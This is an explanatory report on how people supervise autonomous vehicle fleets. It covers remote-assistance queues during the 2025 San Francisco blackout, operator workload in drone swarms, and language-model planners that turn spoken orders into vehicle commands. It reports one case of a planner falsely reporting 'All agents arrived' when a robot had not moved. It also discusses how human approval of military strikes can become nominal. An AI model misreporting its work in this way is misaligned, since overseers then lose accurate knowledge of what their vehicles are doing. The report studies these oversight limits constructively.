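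Sorting commands this way takes care, because the same command can be harmless for one vehicle and dangerous for another. "Stop" is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a taxi in the fast lane or a fixed-wing drone. A fleet-wide emergency command should therefore specify the result the operator wants, such as "end the attack" or "clear the road", and let each vehicle's on-board automation find a safe way to achieve it.

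## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A fleet can also come to a halt when its servers and radio links work, because its vehicles need more help than the people behind them can give. Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends on it:

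fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a vehicle works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The person can help nine other vehicles while the first one works, and gets back to it just as it needs help again.

In practice the number is lower, because vehicles sometimes need help at the same time. If both times vary randomly around their averages, queueing theory predicts that each of the ten vehicles will wait about two minutes for its one minute of help. At any moment, two or three of the ten will be standing still instead of one.

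People also lose track of a vehicle while they deal with the others. If the person needs 30 seconds to work out where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 7. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reports that performance suffers when workload is very low as well as when it is very high, so giving people very little to do does not solve the problem.

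### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

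The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed down, as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, but even if they had been, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars could mostly handle the junctions, but the company could not answer their requests fast enough.

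The delays reached the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the commission, describes three cases:

- At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it before more crews could get in.
- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 pm. It arrived 40 minutes late.
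- At about 5:40 pm, another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area.

Dispatchers who phoned Waymo for help also had to wait. Their 31 calls to its emergency line took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators were receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, so time on hold kept dispatchers from other emergencies. At 5:46 pm Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

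Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and had its cars pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. But the city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm, probably because an empty car returning to its depot still has to cross dark junctions and may still send a help request at each one. More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Service resumed the next day.

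A smaller version of this problem had occurred in the city six months earlier, on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same emergency line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

### How a small queue becomes a large one

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a fleet can cope for hours and then suddenly fail. In it, 800 cars share 10 remote assistants, who each clear 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. A car that requests help stands still until it gets an answer.

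| Each car asks after driving for | Staff busy | Cars waiting or getting an answer | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | A third of the time | 3 | 1 minute |
| 2 hours | Two-thirds of the time | 7 | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | All the time | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 40 minutes | All the time | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 20 minutes | All the time | 600 | 1 hour |

Increasing the rate from one request per car every four hours to one every two hours has almost no effect on the cars, but at one an hour, 200 cars are left stationary. The staff reach their limit at about one request per car every 80 minutes. At higher rates, the queue grows until enough cars are stuck in it to slow the arrival of new requests.

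In the last row, the assistants release 600 cars an hour and each car drives for 20 minutes before it needs help again, so only 200 cars are moving at any time. The other 600 wait about an hour each. Fan-out gives the same result. With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of one minute, each assistant can handle 21 cars, so ten can handle 210.

The queue also grows quickly. If requests jump from one per car every four hours to one every 20 minutes, about 240 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 380 after twenty. Calling in ten more assistants would still leave 400 cars waiting. The company would need about 40 to keep the waits short, and it can't train 30 people that quickly. Waymo has not published how long its cars waited, so outsiders can't check how closely the model matches the real evening.

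### What Waymo changed

Under the model, the possible remedies are fewer requests, more staff and fewer cars on the road. Waymo relied mainly on reducing requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for fewer confirmations. The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it was starting out, and was adapting them to its current scale.

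This remedy works immediately for every car, but it also removes a human check at the riskiest junctions in the city. That is a good trade if the cars are nearly always right, as their record over 7,000 crossings suggests. The remedy does not help in other kinds of emergency, such as an earthquake that fills the streets with rubble but leaves the traffic lights on.

A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an internal alert, so Waymo can act sooner. In the model, reacting after ten minutes instead of twenty would keep about 140 cars out of the queue. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. According to KQED, they also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the company's software. The Voice of San Francisco reports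 that Waymo delayed suspending its service because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, and because the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity were too optimistic.

### What the regulators did

Both of California's robotaxi regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, looked into the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled when it appeared at the commission's conference on 9 January. Waymo released the figures three weeks later and argued that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules.

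San Francisco disagreed and asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The commission's next steps included little of this. On 14 August it approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). In September, Baker proposed rules to his fellow commissioners on matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, but none of the sections is about blackouts or remote staffing (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*).

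The Department of Motor Vehicles went further with its April rules, which require companies to justify how many remote assistants they have available. It has also shown it will act quickly against Waymo. In November it ordered the company's cars off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order was a response to the cars' behaviour at roadworks, not to the blackout.

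The state law behind California's 30-second emergency line requires the person who answers to have "situational awareness of all AVs on the roads", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Nobody can follow hundreds of cars individually, so in practice this person will depend on a screen that highlights the cars in trouble. The law protects firefighters from a 53-minute wait on the phone but sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. Answering the cars sooner would have made many of the phone calls unnecessary.

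### How many people the companies employ

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. The locations and numbers below come from the companies' reply letters.

| Company | Where the assistants work | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "Relatively small number" |
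| Motional | Las Vegas | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | United States, sites not named | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty at any time |
| Zoox | Several centres in the United States | Not disclosed |

Waymo had just over 3,000 cars at the time, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The assistants answer requests from a shared pool, usually within seconds, and do not monitor the cars. Most of the time, the car has resolved the problem itself before the answer arrives.

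Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant could support 43 cars only if each car drove for at least 21 minutes between requests. Waymo's cars may well drive far longer than that between requests on a normal day. A shared pool also lets assistants who normally help cars in Phoenix help cars in San Francisco, but a regional disaster could still generate more requests than the whole pool can answer.

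The companies argue that better software keeps reducing the need for help. Waymo reports that its cars request less help per mile than they used to. Motional says in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These percentages show that Motional's cars have improved at one task, but not how often they still request help with everything else.

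The political argument has been mostly about the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the whole industry and promised a bill with standards for location, delay and qualifications (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It is reasonable to ask whether assistants abroad know American road rules. But messages to or from the Philippines take only a tenth of a second longer than those within the United States, and this hardly matters if a request then waits several minutes in a queue.

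In California, state senator Dave Cortese proposed requiring one remote worker for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then need 1,000 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often the cars need help. Requiring companies to meet a limit on waiting times, even during a surge, would address the problem more directly. The robotics professor Missy Cummings has called for backup remote staff to handle catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail.

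Companies can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available if it gets too high. The orchestrator can improve safety by refusing new rides as soon as the queue for assistance starts to grow. It has to act early, while the cars can still get off the road without much help.

### One commander and a hundred robots

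The Pentagon wants one person to direct many drones, and its research agency, DARPA, tested that idea years before the current contest. DARPA's OFFSET programme sent swarms of drones and ground robots through mock towns at military training sites. One team, CCAST, designed its system to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. For the final exercise, in 2021, it had 183 vehicles (139 drones and 44 ground robots), according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a second team set out to show that one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

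Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and her colleagues measured the workload of CCAST's commander during the final exercise. The commander wore sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate mental and physical workload. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 different robots.

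This is real evidence, since the robots flew and drove outdoors and the commander had real missions to complete, but it is limited. The commander was practised, came from the team that built the system, and worked on a training site where a mistake could not kill a civilian. Completing a mission also does not show that the commander would have noticed a drone going to the wrong building. People were not the only bottleneck, because the vehicles had to take off from a small launch area and got in each other's way.

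Armed forces do not appear to have published comparable measurements from any trial in 2025 or 2026, including the Pentagon's current contest. In academic research, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines what happens to an operator's workload when the number of robots changes, as it would in battle when drones are shot down and replaced.

### Is it still supervision?

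Critics can argue that such supervision is nominal. A commander who divides an hour equally between 100 drones has 36 seconds for each, with no time left to think about the mission as a whole. If 20 drones each find a possible target at the same time, and a careful decision takes one minute, the last decision comes after 20 minutes, when the target may have gone. A commander under that pressure will be tempted to approve strikes without looking closely, and the record will still show that a person approved each one. On civilian roads, nobody watches most Waymo cars at any given moment, so a person may not intervene if a car makes a mistake without requesting help.

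Supporters of large fleets reply that a person should set goals, such as searching a village, and deal with exceptions, while software handles the rest. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier experiments, supports them on workload. Controlling robots by hand was the most demanding method, but when people commanded the swarm as a whole, neither their workload nor the number of instructions they gave changed significantly as the swarm grew.

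The reply is convincing for routine work but weaker for exceptions, because it relies on them being rare and spread out over time. In San Francisco, one power cut raised the same question for hundreds of cars on the same evening. In a battle, jamming or an ambush could have the same effect on a swarm. A commander's approval of a goal is also based only on what the commander knew at the time, so it doesn't account for the families who arrive at the river crossing eight hours later.

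Two measurements would do much to settle the dispute. For robotaxis, regulators could run an emergency drill in which the company's usual staff receive thousands of simulated requests within an hour, on top of their normal work. The results should include the longest waits and the share of wrong answers, because the average wait could be short even if 50 cars waited for an hour. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, and a co-author have proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive.

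To test military supervisors, evaluators could plant errors in a realistic exercise, such as a drone heading for the wrong building or a target that turns out to be an ambulance, and count how many the supervisor catches in time. They would repeat the test with 10, 50 and 100 vehicles, using about 50 planted errors at each fleet size, which would be enough to tell a supervisor who catches 90% from one who catches 70%. If the catch rate holds steady as the fleet grows, the supervisor can still oversee the larger fleet. If it drops sharply between 10 and 50 vehicles, the supervisor's limit lies in that range, even if every mission is completed.

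## Can a language model turn orders into safe vehicle commands?

A supervisor who directs a hundred vehicles through menus spends much of the time clicking. A language-model planner removes most of that work because the supervisor only has to say what should happen. But the vehicles then act on the model's interpretation of the order, which adds a new source of error.

### From a sentence to a moving vehicle

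Suppose two driverless patrol cars are standing at the north gate of a large factory. They are holding back delivery lorries while paramedics treat an injured worker. The dispatcher tells the fleet software: "Keep two vehicles at the north gate until the ambulance has left." The order then goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The dispatcher speaks | The order is ambiguous, because two ambulances are on the site |
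| Structured plan | The model writes tasks in a fixed format | The plan drops the condition "until the ambulance has left" |
| Automatic check | A program looks for forbidden or impossible tasks | The program has no rule for this kind of mistake |
| Human approval | The dispatcher reads a summary and accepts it | The summary looks right, and nobody notices the missing condition |
| Dispatch | The software sends each car its task | Car 17 gets the task meant for car 7 |
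| Replanning | The software swaps in a new car when one needs charging | An outdated position report shows the new car already at the gate |

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured format for plans that direct a fleet of 20 simulated robots. A plan can contain four kinds of action: move a set of robots to a set of places, assemble a formation, dissolve it, or do nothing. A language model arranges these actions to run one after another or at the same time. A conventional planner works out the robots' paths, because language models were unreliable at this in earlier tests.

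A fixed format makes plans easy to check but limits what they can express. None of the four actions makes a vehicle wait for an outside event, so a plan could not include the condition "until the ambulance has left" even if the model interpreted the order correctly.

Some systems check more than a command's format. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-stage check of every command, whose criteria include physical feasibility and safety. The robots do not carry out a command that fails, but the planner may reconsider a deferred one, for instance when conditions have changed.

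### Writing the order as a formula

To find out whether a plan fulfils the order, a checking program needs the order in a form it can evaluate. Engineers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let n be the number of fleet vehicles at the north gate, and let d become true once the ambulance has left. The order is then:

(n ≥ 2) W d

W stands for "weak until". The formula requires at least two vehicles at the gate at every moment before d becomes true, or forever if d never becomes true. The stricter operator U would also require the ambulance to leave eventually. The fleet cannot make an ambulance leave, so with U the checker would reject every plan.

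Suppose the model knows that ambulances usually leave this site within 15 minutes and writes this plan: "Hold cars 4 and 7 at the north gate for 20 minutes, then send both to the depot." A model checker, a program that works through every sequence of events its model of the site allows, finds this one:

| Minute | Cars at the gate | Has the ambulance left? | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
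| 0 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | No | No |

The checker rejects the plan and returns this sequence as the reason. An ordinary test might have missed the fault, because the plan works whenever the ambulance leaves within 20 minutes.

The model can now replace the fixed time with the event: "Hold cars 4 and 7 at the north gate until the gate sensor registers the ambulance driving out, then send both to the depot." Without battery data, the checker treats the cars as able to wait indefinitely and accepts this plan. If its data include car 7's remaining charge of only 40 minutes, it finds another failure, and the plan needs a replacement car that arrives before car 7 leaves.

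### When the order itself was misread

Now suppose the site has two ambulances. Ambulance 1 brought extra paramedics and is about to drive off empty, while ambulance 2 will take the injured worker to hospital. The dispatcher means ambulance 2, but in the language model's formula, d becomes true when ambulance 1 drives out. The plan therefore releases both cars at that moment. The checker accepts the plan because it matches the formula. The lorries then fill the gateway just as ambulance 2 needs it.

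*As You Wish* (2026) presents a system for farm robots in which language models turn a general goal into a mission plan and into the temporal-logic formulas for verifying it. This saves an expert's time, and the check can still catch a plan that omits half of a condition. But when the same model writes both the plan and the formulas, a misreading can easily end up in both, which makes it a small common-cause failure.

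A second model could write the formula independently, but it might also pick the more obvious ambulance. It is safer for the software to ask which ambulance the dispatcher means, or for the approval screen to show the consequence: "Both cars will leave when ambulance 1 drives out." A dispatcher with a minute to spare would probably notice the mistake, but might miss it when approving the fortieth plan of the hour.

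Tuzov and colleagues recorded comparable errors in simulation. An operator asked for robots to line up in a column, and the first plan was correct. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the new plan put the robots side by side. This plan passed the format check, and the robots carried it out. They went no further because the path planner found no route for the group's next move.

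In another run, the software reported "All agents arrived" although one requested robot had never moved. Replanning had removed that robot from the list, and the report covered only the robots still on it. In the factory, the same fault could make the software report success while one car was still at the gate. Tuzov and colleagues therefore recommend that the software list separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived.

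### How often the plans pass

The same researchers tested eight language models, released between 2024 and 2026, on 44 orders, repeating each order five times. Five smaller models running on a desktop computer produced acceptable plans in 70.0% to 87.3% of attempts. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, running on a remote server, did best at 95.0%. These figures may overstate the models' performance, because the test checked only selected requirements. For example, one order specified where the robots should go, but the test did not check whether the plan sent them there.

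Forcing the models to answer strictly in the plan format had mixed results. That version of Qwen improved slightly, from 93.2% to 95.0%, but a smaller Qwen model on the desktop computer fell from 87.3% to 19.1%. An operator who takes this precaution therefore has to test it with the exact model and software in use.

The results looked better in the simulated missions, where the robots completed every task in all 13 language-planned runs that the researchers selected, although two of those runs replaced earlier ones that had stalled with one task unfinished. The researchers repeated the stalled runs after adding a rule that stops two robots from going to collect the same cargo. A fixed script with no language model completed one of the missions in an average of 204 simulated seconds, compared with 252 to 260 for the language models. In this small comparison, using a language model made the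 fleet easier to command but did not speed it up.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) tested how well eleven small open models turn an order into a behaviour tree, a diagram of actions and conditions that robots can follow. A conventional program called a parser rejects any tree with a broken structure or an action outside an approved list. Falcon3-Instruct-10B, a model from late 2024, was among the best when it had examples to copy, but without examples none of its 50 trees passed. After the model had extra training on 2,063 artificial pairs of orders and trees, its pass rate was 72% without examples and 98% with two.

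Majeed and Majid stress that passing the parser does not make a tree correct. One of their orders is for the robots to wander until they detect a target, approach it and then turn red to signal success. A tree in which the robots turn red first would be wrong even if it used only approved actions.

Drone experiments have measured whether the mission succeeded. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a single instruction started a search by several drones, which located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports a 94.0% success rate for a system in which a person must approve each action beforehand. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) compares six language models on four drone missions and concludes that the model needs a separate layer of software around it to limit what the model can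 call on and report back what the drones are doing.

Success rates of about 95% are impressive for software that takes orders in everyday language, but most of these results come from simulators. Stronger models than those Tuzov and Majeed tested were available by late 2026 and would probably score higher.

### Why 99% is not enough

Even a much better model can leave a busy fleet with frequent errors. If a planner gets each command right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 commands is

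1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. A dispatcher who gives 200 orders in a shift would see a mistake on most days. To bring the risk down to 1% per shift, the planner could make only about one error in 20,000 commands.

Errors are often not independent, but Tuzov and colleagues' results show that this varies greatly between models. Gemma 3 12B failed 63 of its 220 attempts, and 60 of those failures came from 12 orders that it got wrong all five times. An operator can find such errors by testing and then forbid those orders. The largest Qwen model failed only 11 attempts with the strict format, but it handled every order correctly at least once. Its errors are rarer but harder to find, because an order that worked in testing can fail later.

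Google researchers designed a test to measure this kind of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Fleet planners need similar consistency because dispatchers give much the same order in slightly different words every day.

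Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text questions. This matters if a planner uses a camera picture to decide whether the ambulance has left or how many cars are at the gate. The operator can avoid some of the risk by taking both facts from a gate sensor and the cars' position reports.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also consists of single questions rather than fleet missions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly over the previous six months, so the gap may be closing.

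### The Fury demonstration

The best-known demonstration with real vehicles came from the American start-up Scout AI. In February 2026 it released a video of its orchestrator, Fury, directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Jacobs, drawing on a Wired report, describes the demonstration in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Someone entered a single command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller models on the vehicles. The ground vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, one of which destroyed a truck used as a test target.

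The demonstration shows that a language model can direct several real vehicles outdoors from one order. It was a single mission with a few vehicles, so it provides little evidence of how often the planner makes mistakes.

The safety claims come from the company. Scout AI (2026) states that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before acting, enforces limits on timing and authority across the fleet, and keeps a person in the loop to supervise. It also says that Fury can work when communications are poor. The company did not report how many attempts it made, how often a commander rejected a plan, or how Fury handles an ambiguous order.

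Jacobs reports that the final attack ran without real-time human intervention. This fits the company's account if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched. However, Fury changes its plan as the situation develops, and in the video it redirected other vehicles after a drone found the target. Scout AI does not say whether a commander must approve such changes. If not, the vehicles may be following a plan that the commander did not approve.

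Fury also reads the documentation for each type of vehicle and writes instructions in that vehicle's format. This would make it much easier to add new vehicles to a fleet, but if the model mistook feet for metres in the documentation, every vehicle of that type could receive wrong altitudes. An automatic check could catch this if an engineer had entered the correct units separately.

Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes Fury's model as a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a written instruction and produces instructions for a robot. The visual errors reported in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore a reason to test Fury's visual perception separately, although Kelly and colleagues examined general-purpose models, not Fury. Scout AI itself estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

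### Translating an order or deciding what it means

Entrants in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest gave language models different amounts of responsibility. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a bid led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Applied Intuition would supply the swarm's interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would supply the software to coordinate the drones. An open-source OpenAI model would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or choose targets.

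Some defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to that, but SpaceX and xAI went further, The Decoder reports. Several people familiar with the contest worried about turning speech into operational decisions without a person in between.

The limit is easiest to apply to precise orders. The Pentagon's example is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where USV stands for uncrewed surface vessel. This leaves the model little to decide, although it could still get the number wrong or include a boat that is being refuelled. An order such as "watch the harbour entrance" leaves open how many boats to send, where to put them and how long they should stay. If the language model fills in those details, it is planning, even if the contract describes its role differently.

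The same difficulty seems to arise in the bid, whose diagram puts OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines. A clearer division would have the language model fill in only the details the commander has given and prompt for the rest. Conventional software or a person would then choose the boats.

OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the company plans to enforce this partly by keeping its models in data centres and off the weapons. That is a weak safeguard for an orchestrator, because a model in a data centre can direct a whole fleet as long as the radio link works.

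In Europe, Airbus is developing a military system that divides the work among about 90 specialised AI agents, one of which can send drones or satellites to gather information. Airbus aims to prevent invented answers and make results traceable. Traceability would help investigators find which agent misread an order, but it would not stop the drones from acting on the misreading.

### Does checking make the planner safe enough?

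Supporters of checked planners point out that the language model's plans must pass a check before vehicles act on them. In CommandSwarm, the model proposes a behaviour tree, and the robots can carry it out only if the parser accepts it. If a planner makes one error in 100 commands and such checks catch 99% of its errors, the chance of at least one error getting through in 200 commands falls from 87% to 2%. Run-time assurance on each vehicle can then block some of the remaining dangerous commands. Human dispatchers also mishear and forget things, so an imperfect planner can still be an improvement.

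Critics reply that no check catches 99% of every kind of error. A parser may catch every invented action but miss every case where the model confuses ambulances. As models improve, obvious format errors will probably become rarer first, so misreadings could make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that their system does not yet prove safety while the robots are running. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States needs this kind of technology to remain competitive, but warns that it is hard to verify that the models behave reliably.

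The critics have the better argument about open-ended orders, because nobody can write down in advance every condition that "secure the site" implies. The supporters' case is stronger for a limited set of routine orders. Engineers can write and test the formula for "keep a number of vehicles at a place until an event" once, and have the language model fill in only the number, place and event. The software can read these back to the dispatcher, as pilots repeat instructions to air traffic control. The ambulance mistake would still be possible, but the dispatcher would have a good chance of noticing it.

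Most existing tests cannot settle the disagreement because they stop before commands reach a vehicle's autopilot software. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) notes that three larger drone benchmarks score only a model's answers or its planning inside their own simulators. In the paper's own test missions, commands pass through a safety layer, which can refuse them, before reaching the drone's autopilot software. The missions range from hovering at 20 metres to flying 50 kilometres north, which a safety layer might have good reason to refuse.

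A decisive test would cover the whole chain and judge the result against what the person meant. People who did not build the planner would write 200 realistic orders and record, before seeing any plan, what the vehicles should do. Some orders would be ambiguous, and some would arrive with outdated position reports or manipulated instructions. The evaluators would word each order five ways and run each wording ten times with simulated vehicles, for a total of 10,000 runs. Human dispatchers would approve or reject a sample of the plans under realistic time pressure, and also carry out some of the same orders through ordinary menus.

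The most important result would be the number of wrong outcomes that passed every check. The evaluators should also count the good plans that the checks rejected, since a planner that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the language model caused no more undetected mistakes than the menus, an operator could reasonably use it for those kinds of orders. If most of the undetected mistakes were misreadings, stricter format checks would not help, and the developers would need to make the planner ask more questions.

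## Can trials and mileage show that a fleet is safe?

People can assess a fleet's safety by running it and counting what goes wrong, instead of arguing about how its software works. Waymo's robotaxis provide the best data, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance in the same areas, while its cars had about three. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's figures are roughly 1,020 for human drivers and 180 for its cars. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

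The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, by Waymo's own researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that the federal road safety regulator requires, and the human ones from police records. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human figure to compensate. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

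The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the record with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

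These judgements are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes. The study excluded freeways, and its results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026) estimates this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes from several companies. Of the crashes compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with an inflated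 airbag also fell by 82%. Empty cars therefore make the reduction in injuries look larger, but they don't explain why the cars crash less.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars drive well in the places studied. It is much weaker evidence about the orchestrator, partly because the comparison is adjusted for location. That adjustment is right for judging the driving, but it hides the effect of sending cars to more dangerous streets. Suppose an orchestrator moves its cars from quiet streets, where human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and the robotaxis have 0.4, to busy ones, where the rates are 6 and 1.2. The robotaxis still crash 80% less often per mile than human drivers, but three times as often as they did on the quiet streets.

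Crash records also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for ten minutes. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Koopman argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that safety dashboards can play down traffic jams and unusual failures.

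Waymo says it decides what is safe enough before each software release, through tests and a safety case, and does not claim that its mileage settles the question. IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

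### How little a quiet year proves

Mass stoppages are rare, so an operator may have a whole year without one. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much such a record proves. Suppose an event has probability p in each trial. The chance of n independent trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

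(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

The rule shows why fatal crashes are hard to study. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower, and each fatal crash would raise that number. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

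A fleet can cover many miles and still provide few trials for fleet-wide events. A thousand cars running for a year produce 365,000 car-days. If none of them breaks down, and breakdowns are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one breakdown per 122,000 car-days. But for common-cause failures, such as the one that probably stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan, the year contains only 365 trials, one per day. If no mass stoppage occurs in that year, the upper limit is 3/365 per day, or about three a year.

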